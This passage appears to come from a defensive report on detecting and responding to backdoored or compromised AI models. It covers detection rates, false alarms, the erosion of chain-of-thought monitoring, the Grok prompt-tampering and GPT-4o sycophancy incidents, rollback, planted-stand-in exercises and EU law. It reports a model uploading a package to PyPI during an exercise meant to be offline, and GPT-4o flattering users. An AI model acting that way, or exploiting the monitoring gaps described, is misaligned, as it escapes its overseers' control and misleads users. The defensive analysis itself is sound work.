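The service with ten million daily requests also illustrates how long detection takes. One request in a million contains the trigger, so 100,000 laboratory tests would probably have missed it. Suppose the provider runs a detector on the answers to a random 1 per cent of live requests, and the detector catches half of the bad answers it checks.

The detector reads 100,000 requests a day, and on average 0.1 of them is triggered. It catches half of those, or 0.05 a day, which is one true detection in about 20 days. By then the backdoor has activated about 200 times. In general:

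**average number of triggered requests up to the first true detection = 1 / (share of requests read × share of bad answers caught)**

With these figures, the backdoor would fire an average of 1 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 200 times before it was detected, however rare the trigger. If it fired only once a day, detection would take 200 days instead of 20. A rarer trigger gives the attacker more time, and the provider can reduce the harm only by reading more or by recognising more of the activations it reads.

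Twenty days is also only an average. The provider has about a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing in that time, and a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing in 60 days, after 600 triggered requests.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of normal requests, it raises about 100 false alarms a day. Over 20 days, reviewers would have to check about 2,000 false alarms to reach one real alarm, which they would then have to recognise.

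In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem for systems that look for intruders on a network. His starting example is a medical test that gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive still has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because the healthy people are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces most of the positive results. For an alarm, the calculation is:

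**share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Here p is the share of events that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of normal events it wrongly flags.

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers make a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten entries each, so p, the fraction of entries that come from intrusions, is 0.00002. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion produces alarms that are real 66 per cent of the time. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions, the figure falls to 58 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate.

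The trigger in the service with ten million requests is 20 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusions, and only 0.05 per cent of the alarms are real. A detector that caught every bad answer would raise that share to 0.1 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the existing detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one request in two million.

Axelsson expected people to ignore an alarm that was usually false, but he had no experimental evidence from computer security. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also assumed an office with a single security officer, who could look at only a few alarms. A provider today can have software review the alarms first, which weakens his conclusion but doesn't change his arithmetic.

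### Targeted sampling and a second review

A provider can read the same number of requests but choose them better. Suppose a quick rule picks out the riskiest 1 per cent, such as changes to code that handles logins, and 6 of the day's 10 triggered requests fall in that group. Triggered requests are then 60 times as common among the requests the detector reads as in the day's traffic overall. The detector catches three of them a day but still raises about 100 false alarms.

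A slower check can then review every alarm. It might rerun the request on an older version that the provider trusts, or have a stronger model examine the code. Suppose this check keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms and dismisses 98 per cent of the false ones. All these rates are invented, but they show how the two measures work together:

| What the detector reads | True detections a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | Average wait for a true detection | Triggered requests by then |
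|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random 1% | 0.05 | 100 | 0.05% | 20 days | 200 |
| Random 1%, with second review | 0.045 | 2 | 2% | 22 days | 222 |
| Every request | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 hours | 2 |
| Targeted 1% | 3 | 100 | 3% | 8 hours | 3 |
| Targeted 1%, with second review | 2.7 | 2 | 57% | 9 hours | 4 |

Targeting speeds up detection, and the second review removes most false alarms. With both, people have about five alarms a day to check, and more than half are real.

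The second review has to use different evidence from the first. Otherwise it will tend to confirm the first one's mistakes, and far more than 2 per cent of the false alarms will get through.

Targeting also depends on guessing correctly where the harm will occur. A rule that selects login code would miss a backdoor that corrupts financial reports. The provider can also read some requests at random in case it guesses wrong, but this is slow. If it reads 0.1 per cent of requests this way, random reading alone takes an average of 200 days to find the backdoor.

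One real alarm can be enough to expose the whole attack. Investigators can replay the request that set it off on an isolated copy of the model, removing parts of the request to find which ones the bad answer depends on. Those parts should contain the trigger, and investigators can then search the logs for every other request that contained it.

### The decline of visible reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, called monitoring a model's visible reasoning a promising method, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and could easily be lost. It recommended using the method alongside existing safety methods. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) asked developers to measure and publish how readable their models' reasoning is. It also advised them, other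 things being equal, not to train the reasoning to "look nice". Such training could teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour.

OpenAI has described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this could change. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, similarly found from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that existing oversight methods largely worked, but relied on features of current models that were likely to erode. It also found that newer methods were not ready to replace them. The features could erode if, for example, models were designed to reason entirely in their internal numbers, without writing any of their reasoning down.

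During AISI's tests of frontier models before release, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor models. They found that by December many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A provider that relies mainly on reading the model's reasoning should therefore expect to miss more misbehaviour with newer models, and this may be hard to notice. If a monitor raises fewer alarms after an update, the new model may be behaving better, or its reasoning may reveal less. The provider has to measure the monitor's miss rate again for each new model to find out which.

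A monitor can check a model's actions even when its reasoning is unreadable. It can hold back a suspicious command, undo it or ask the model for another answer. Experts interviewed by UK AISI disagreed about whether this would be enough to prevent harm. If the model has a backdoor, asking it again would probably not help, because the trigger is still in the request. An answer from an older, trusted model would be safer. Blocking would also hold up legitimate requests, about 10,000 a day if a detector with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate checked all ten million.

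### Two problems that users noticed

In spring 2025, two widely used chatbots began to misbehave after changes that their developers later reversed. Only one of the changes was unauthorised.

Early on 14 May, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Users noticed the same day because Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa under unrelated posts, including a question about HBO's name changes, according to Teslarati's *xAI tackles Grok’s unsolicited responses after unauthorized change*. The next day, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

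The standing instructions should stay the same between approvals. Software that continually compared the text in use with the approved copy could have detected this change within seconds, whatever the new wording was. A hash check on the weights would not have caught it.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to add checks on who could edit them and to set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to IT-Online. The company already had a reason to tighten control. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that an employee had made an unapproved change to the instructions in February. Nor did the promised measures end Grok's troubles. In July it began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another directive, as described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling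 itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

The other case was a routine update rather than an attack. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The model had received five major updates since its launch, according to Willison (2025), and OpenAI's own checks had let this one through.

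*OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (Constellation Research, 2025) reports that users soon noticed GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI concluded that it should test for personality problems as seriously as for any other safety risk, so a problem found in use became something to check before the next release.

Both cases show that a provider can reverse a bad change within days once it knows about it. They provide much less evidence about hidden backdoors, because the misbehaviour was public and obvious to people who weren't looking for it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They would hardly miss a change in the tone of many of its answers, but they could easily miss ten flawed pieces of code a day.

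### Releasing in stages and rolling back

Providers can limit the damage by releasing a new version to a small share of users first. If the service with ten million daily requests starts with 1 per cent of its traffic, the detector can check every request to the new version with no more work than before. It still takes an average of 20 days to find the backdoor, because it checks only 0.1 triggered requests a day, but by then the backdoor has activated about twice instead of 200 times.

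Few providers would wait that long. A three-day trial at this size would find the backdoor only about 14 per cent of the time, and an attacker who supplies the trigger personally can wait until the full release. Staged release works much better against problems like GPT-4o's flattery. One per cent of ChatGPT's users was five million people, enough to notice a change in tone. The users still on the old version also give the provider a baseline.

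When monitoring confirms a serious problem, the quickest remedy is usually to roll back to an earlier version. To do this, the provider needs to have kept the old weights with their instructions and settings, and a recorded hash to check that nobody has altered the stored copy.

The older version must also predate the compromise. If an attacker replaced the weights on the serving computers last week, any approved copy from before then will do. If the backdoor came from poisoned pre-training data, every version built on that base model may contain it, and the provider may have to switch to an unrelated model for a while.

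The provider can temporarily block requests that contain the trigger or stop the model from running commands. Blocking one exact phrase is unreliable, because Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on one politician's name also responded to others. The provider should also keep an isolated copy of the compromised model so that investigators can look for further triggers.

### Tracing descendants and retraining

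A compromised model may already have passed its behaviour to other models. Banerjee and Aarne warn that it could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the training data it writes. The provider therefore has to find every model built from the compromised weights and every dataset that contains the compromised model's outputs. The provider should also look for models whose training used the compromised model to grade answers or filter data, because a biased grader can shape another model without writing any of its training text.

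The list can grow quickly. Cursor has described updating Composer about every five hours. At that pace, a company would release about 96 versions in the example's average detection time of 20 days. If each version built on the last, all of them would be suspect.

A company can do this search internally if it has recorded which model wrote each training example. Outsiders may also have trained models on the compromised model's answers, and the provider usually can't trace those models. It can at least announce which versions were affected and when they were in use.

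Software that the compromised model wrote also needs checking. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, companies rewrite such software wholesale. Companies could avoid this by searching the logs for answers to requests containing a known trigger. At ten triggered requests a day, nine months of use would produce about 2,700 suspect answers out of 2.7 billion. The search works only if the logs cover all nine months and investigators have found every trigger.

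The provider then has to repair or replace the model. Training the bad behaviour away takes less work, and Souly and colleagues weakened a simple backdoor this way when they knew what it did. But the sleeper agents kept their backdoors through standard safety training, so if other triggers may exist, apparent success is weak evidence that the model is safe. It is safer to retrain without the poisoned data, starting from a checkpoint saved before that data entered. If it entered early in pre-training, this could mean repeating most of the training.

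### Weights that people have already downloaded

Monitoring and withdrawal don't work well once a developer has published the weights. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in NIST's workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can delete the files from its page, and a hub such as Hugging Face can block further downloads, but existing copies keep working.

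The publisher can announce the hashes of the affected files so that people can look for them. Searching by hash misses copies that someone has rounded to lower precision, converted to another format or trained further. Some of these copies will also have new names, and their users may not know which model they came from.

Nobody can watch all the copies centrally, either. If a company's own copy handles 10,000 requests a day and the trigger appears in one request in a million, the company will receive it about once in 100 days. A detector that checks everything and catches half the triggers would take 200 days on average to catch one. A thousand such companies together would receive the trigger ten times a day, but unless they share what they find, each may dismiss a single strange answer as an ordinary mistake.

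Many people use open models through a hosting company, which can monitor its own service. If Kimi K2.5 had contained a backdoor, Moonshot could not have withdrawn the copy that Cursor built Composer 2 on, but Cursor could have stopped offering Composer 2. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers look for backdoors with probes and scanners that a closed model's customers can't use, but nobody can then make everyone stop using the model if they find one.

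### The privacy objection

Monitoring and tracing require the provider to look at what people write, and sometimes to store it for months. People discuss their health, their work and their relationships with chatbots, and a company's requests may contain its unpublished code. Rao and colleagues cite therapy apps as a case where a model handles very private information. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of someone's activity can still identify them. The law, or the provider's contracts with business customers, may also forbid sharing logs without consent.

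Developers can protect users' privacy by publishing or studying only summaries of many conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio works this way, but its developers acknowledge that protecting privacy means losing detail. That loss is serious for detecting backdoors. If only ten requests in ten million trigger a backdoor, a summary that protects individuals by leaving out small groups would probably omit them.

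Another reply is to let software do nearly all the reading. In the example with targeted sampling and a second review, people would see about five requests a day out of ten million, and the provider could delete the rest after the automated checks. That protects privacy well, but investigators who discover a trigger nine months later couldn't search the deleted requests. Some monitoring systems instead stay entirely inside the organisation that uses the model and have other safeguards on who can read the logs.

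Business customers can keep long-term records of their own requests and answers without giving them to the provider. After the provider withdraws the model, it tells customers which trigger to search for, and each customer searches its own records to find which of its code is suspect. This would not help most individual users, who keep no such records and would have to rely on the provider's shorter archive.

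## Testing the layers together and dividing the budget

To find out how many attacks would get past both layers, a defender has to measure the conditional miss rate, which is the share of attacks missed by the gate that monitoring also misses.

### Running a joint exercise

In a joint exercise, a small team plants harmless stand-ins for real compromises and follows them through the real gate and into monitored use. A stand-in for a malicious package might do nothing except contact an internal address that no other program uses. A stand-in for a backdoored model might make a harmless, recognisable mistake whenever it sees a certain phrase. The exercise has six steps:

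1. The team lists the compromises it worries about and builds several stand-ins for each, some crude and some well hidden.
2. It records the hash and location of every stand-in and prepares a way to switch each one off.
3. It submits them through the usual channels, mixed with real work, without warning the staff who run the gate or the monitoring.
4. It lets the survivors into use on systems that do realistic work but hold no customer data, and activates them about as often as an attacker would.
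5. After a period fixed in advance, it counts which survivors monitoring caught, how long each took and whether anyone acted on the alarm.
6. It removes every stand-in, checks the removals against its records and investigates each one that both layers missed.

The team has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. If a stand-in imitates password theft, for example, it should count as caught only if staff cancel the exposed test password before a thief could plausibly have used it, so an alarm that nobody reads for five days would be a miss.

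Some compromises never go through the gate, as when someone swaps the weights on a serving computer. The team should test these too, but count them separately because the gate cannot catch them.

Stand-ins can escape a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI during an exercise that was supposed to have no internet connection. Stand-ins should therefore contain no working malware or real credentials, and nobody should use a deliberately backdoored model to train another one. One senior member of the response team also needs access to the records, so that staff don't dismiss a real attack as part of the exercise.

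Banerjee and Aarne want the American government to organise related exercises, in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison frontier models. If a poisoned model passed its tests, the exercise would also have to continue while the model was in monitored use to measure the overlap between layers.

### An example with 200 stand-ins

Suppose the team plants 200 stand-ins. The gate catches 180, and monitoring catches 12 of the remaining 20. The other 8 get past both layers, so monitoring's conditional miss rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 per cent.

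To compare this with a separate test of monitoring, the team can also run the 180 that the gate caught on an isolated copy of the monitored system. Suppose the full results are:

| | Monitoring catches | Monitoring misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gate catches | 158 | 22 | 180 |
| Gate misses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

Testing the gate and monitoring separately would have shown only that the gate misses 10 per cent and monitoring misses 15 per cent. Someone who assumed that the two layers miss independently would expect 1.5 per cent, or 3 stand-ins, to get past both, but 8 did. The same miss rates would fit any number from 0 to 20.

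With only 20 survivors, the 40 per cent figure is uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 19 to 64 per cent, so monitoring might catch anywhere from little more than a third to about four-fifths of what the gate misses. The result is still good evidence of overlap, because if monitoring missed only 15 per cent of survivors on average, it would miss 8 or more of the 20 in fewer than 1 in 100 exercises.

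The interval also assumes that the survivors are separate cases. If the team made ten of them from one template, monitoring will probably catch all ten or none, so the true uncertainty is larger.

To measure a rate near 40 per cent to within 10 percentage points, the team would need about 90 survivors, which would mean planting about 900 stand-ins if the gate miss rate stayed the same. It could save work by planting more of the kinds the gate usually misses. It would then have to report the rate for each kind separately, or weight the rates by how common it expects each kind to be, because the combined figure would no longer describe the original mix.

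### Shared causes to look for

The defenders may learn more from the 8 stand-ins that got past both layers than from the rate, since someone can investigate why each one got through. They can also find several likely causes without planting anything, by supposing that each account, supplier, model and team in turn has been compromised and asking which layer would still work.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both layers | What to check |
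|---|---|---|
| One set of credentials | A thief can approve a release and switch off its alarms | Which controls each account can change |
| One supplier | A bad update disables the scanner and the monitor together | Which tools would fail if the supplier were compromised |
| One model as reviewer and monitor | It overlooks the same flaw twice | Whether an unrelated model or a person catches the double misses |
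| One team able to alter logs and releases | An insider can ship a change and erase the record | Whether another team holds a copy of the logs |
| One record of normal behaviour | If staff made it from a compromised model, the compromise looks normal | Whether an independent version behaves the same way |

Stolen credentials had this effect at LiteLLM in October, when the attacker used them to both weaken the release rules and erase records. A security tool can also be a shared cause, as with the scanner that exposed LiteLLM's publishing token in March.

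The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker who controls the filters on a model's inputs and outputs could switch off protection for chosen users or requests while everything looks normal to security monitoring. If the monitoring system receives only what the filters pass on, the defender should give it an independent copy of some of the original traffic.

Removing shared causes costs money. A team of three can't have separate release and logging departments, but it can pay an outside service to hold logs that none of the three can delete.

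### The economic case for reacting

Prevention is expensive, and the attacks it guards against may never come. Some economists and computer scientists have therefore argued for spending less in advance and responding to the attacks that occur.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a company's systems as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to the database behind it. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and money spent on a step makes it more expensive to attack. In each round, the attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget and chooses a route. The defender then sees the route and moves some of the budget to the steps on it.

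They compare this reactive defender with one who knows the whole system in advance but has to commit to a single division of the budget. On average, the attacker's profit per round against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against the best fixed defence by at most:

**B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + m) / T**

B is the budget, E is the number of possible steps and T is the number of attacks so far. Each step has a size, which is larger for steps that are harder to defend, and m is the average of 1 divided by that size. With 100 steps of size 1, the limit after 10 attacks is slightly more than the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing at that point. It falls to about 21 per cent of the budget after 100 attacks and 5 per cent after 1,000.

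A reactive defender can also do better than one who plans ahead with poor information. Suppose ten machines look equally attractive but only one holds anything valuable. A defender who doesn't know which machine that is will spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return will be ten times what it would be against a defender who knew. The reactive defender learns which machine is valuable by seeing where the attacks occur.

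The result assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move money freely, and that the defender sees each attack after it happens. The reactive defender in this model still spends money on prevention, by making attacks harder, and uses monitoring to decide where to spend it, so "reactive" doesn't mean replacing the gate with monitoring. The result is therefore a reason not to commit the prevention budget too early, and it makes good monitoring more valuable.

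Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, reach a similar conclusion from uncertainty. Their defender faces 25 possible threats and can buy a defence against each, but has only a rough idea of how much each attack costs the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack that is still open, provided it is profitable. The table compares a defender who must buy everything at the start with one who can add defences later:

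| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, can add later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (0) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, the defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first than the one with a single chance to buy, and suffers more than twice as many attacks. But the return on security spending rises from 31.2 to 52.8 per cent, because less is spent on unneeded defences. At high uncertainty, the defender with a single chance gives up on defence, while the one who can wait buys seven defences at the start. Being able to respond later can therefore either reduce or increase early prevention.

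A defender can also pay to reduce the uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to include work before deployment that helps the defender learn more about the weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. Model audits and trial runs in isolation might do the same for AI, though less reliably for backdoors.

### Irreversible harm and unnoticed backdoors

Both models assume that the defender can survive losing some rounds. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs the defender $25,000, and the $1 million asset returns 5 per cent, or $50,000. At moderate uncertainty, waiting leads to 3.7 more attacks per 100 rounds, an average extra loss of $925 a round. If each attack destroyed the whole asset, the extra attacks would cost $37,000 a round, nearly three-quarters of the return. A sensible defender would then buy more protection at the start.

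Barth and colleagues accept that reacting is a poor defence against catastrophic attacks, since defenders may have no later chance to apply what they learned. The same problem arises with a backdoored model whose weights are already public.

An undetected backdoor is an even more awkward case. Barth and colleagues' method allocates no money to defending a step until the defender has seen an attacker use it, so defences against backdoors get no budget if no backdoor is ever discovered. The money goes to attacks that are easier to see. A company that followed its own incident record might find several stolen tokens and no backdoored models, then cut its model testing even if some of its models had backdoors.

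The budget is also less flexible in practice than in the model. A developer that discovers poisoned pre-training data can pay for better filters, but those filters will protect only the next model. And people who can audit a model's weights are harder to hire at short notice than people who can change a firewall rule.

How success is measured also matters. Barth and colleagues try to reduce the attacker's profit or return, hoping that the attacker will go elsewhere. This works better against a thief than against a government willing to spend heavily on one target. Böhme and Moore note that their model ignores costs to the public, which can be large in a supply chain. When LiteLLM's release system failed, for instance, attackers stole its customers' credentials.

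Joint exercises partly solve the problem of unnoticed attacks by revealing weaknesses that no known attacker has used. If several planted backdoors get past both layers, the defender can move money towards backdoor defences as if a real attack had occurred. The sensible compromise is to commit money in advance to addressing harms that are irreversible or likely to go unnoticed, and to allocate the rest based on real attacks and exercise results.

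### Which layer to improve first

Suppose the defender in the 200-stand-in example can afford either to halve the gate's misses or to halve the conditional miss rate. Either choice would cut the number that get past both layers from 8 to 4. But an attack that monitoring catches may already have done some harm, so the defender should count that as well:

**total harm = attacks missed by both + h × attacks caught by monitoring**

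Here h is the harm an attack does before monitoring stops it, as a fraction of the harm it would do if nobody caught it. It is 0 if monitoring prevents all harm, and close to 1 if most of the harm happens within seconds.

| | h = 0 | h = 0.25 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current layers | 8 | 11 | 18.8 |
| Half as many gate misses | 4 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Half the conditional miss rate | 4 | 8 | 18.4 |

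When harm happens quickly, better detection prevents almost none of it, while a better gate halves the damage. When harm happens slowly, the defender should choose whichever improvement costs less. This comparison assumes that a stricter gate doesn't let through only the attacks that are hardest to detect. If it does, the gate's advantage is smaller.

### Dividing the budget in three organisations

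These divisions are rough judgements to start from, and an organisation should change them when its exercises point elsewhere:

| Organisation | Checks before use | Monitoring, limits and response | Joint exercises |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frontier developer with a closed model | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Firm using a hosted model | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| Small team running open weights | 60% | 30% | 10% |

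A frontier developer controls its training data, weights and servers, so it can use every method in both layers. Mistakes made before training are the hardest to reverse, which justifies spending a large share of the budget on data records, filters and access controls. The developer also sees traffic from all its customers and can detect patterns that no single customer could. If it plans to publish the weights, it should move most of the monitoring budget into checks before release.

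A firm that rents a model over the internet can't inspect the weights or stop the provider from changing them. Plexal and GCSCC say such firms face opaque model behaviour and dependence on the provider. In their small survey, 28 per cent of participants reported changing vendors over trust or compliance problems. The firm should therefore spend most of its budget on limiting what the model can do, recording its requests and answers, and keeping a tested alternative ready.

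The firm also has its own components to check. Many companies connect a hosted model to a retrieval system, which finds relevant company documents and adds them to each request. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, tampering with the component that matches documents to questions could make the system retrieve wrong or harmful text for particular requests. The firm can plant stand-ins there without the provider's help.

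A small team running open weights has the opposite problem. It can inspect everything but has few people to do it, and nobody may be awake when an alarm goes off. It benefits most from cheap measures that work without constant attention, such as fixed versions, safe file formats, a waiting period for new packages and a machine that can contact only approved addresses. It can run a joint exercise with ten stand-ins in an afternoon, which would give only a crude miss rate but could show whether anyone reads the alarms.

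### What guidance and EU law ask for

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* divides AI security work into four phases (design, develop, deploy and operate) and lists 15 families of controls. Eleven of them, including access control, supply chain security and logging, appear in all four phases. RAND says this repetition is intentional, because a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system. Runtime monitoring appears only in the deploy and operate phases.

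However, repeating a control doesn't make it independent. If one login system protects both the training computers and the live service, a flaw in it affects both. RAND uses weighted lists of known threats to rank the controls in each phase by how much risk they might reduce, and presents the ranking as a starting point. An organisation could use it to choose its first controls, then run a joint exercise to check whether those controls miss the same attacks.

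The Coalition for Secure AI asks more of model developers than of anyone else, including signed checkpoints and a detailed record of training data. Its advice to organisations that use models covers the parts around the model, such as filters and access to the service. That division works well for a hosted model, but a team that downloads open weights and trains them further needs both sets of advice.

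The EU's AI Act places legal duties on both layers, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed many of them. The dates now are:

| Duty | Who it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents | Frontier developers | Since 2 August 2025, or by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
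| Resist tampering and make agreements with suppliers | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Monitor systems after sale | Providers of high-risk AI systems | In practice, the same dates as the row above |

CMS confirms that rules for general-purpose models have applied to frontier developers since August 2025, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the later deadline for older models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from their high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 115* describes duties to secure the model and its physical infrastructure, where appropriate throughout the model's lifecycle, and to report serious incidents promptly, so developers have obligations both before and after deployment.

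Using a hosted model or open weights doesn't automatically make a company the provider of a high-risk system. A company that uses a model to tidy its meeting notes would normally avoid a provider's duties, while one that sells a tool for ranking job applicants could face them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the measures must suit the risks and should address data and model poisoning where appropriate. iTeh's *prEN 18282* describes a draft European standard that covers preventing, detecting and responding to such attacks.

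Article 72 covers the second layer, monitoring after deployment. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", including data from the organisations that use them (Springlex, *Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). The Omnibus didn't postpone this article directly, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of those rules apply.

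A provider could satisfy both duties with two layers that miss the same attacks, because the Act doesn't require it to measure the overlap. The guidance on monitoring plans would be a good place to recommend joint exercises.

The Act may also help a firm that builds a high-risk system on a hosted model. Its amended Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier specifies the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. When negotiating that agreement, the firm could ask for notice of model changes and permission to run planted tests. The rule exempts free, open-source tools, but not general-purpose models, even those with open weights.

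Small companies can use a simpler form for their technical documents, and many can simplify parts of their quality management, but they must still protect and monitor high-risk systems. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act generally covers it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Until then, an old system with an undiscovered backdoor could remain in use without meeting the requirements on tampering or monitoring.
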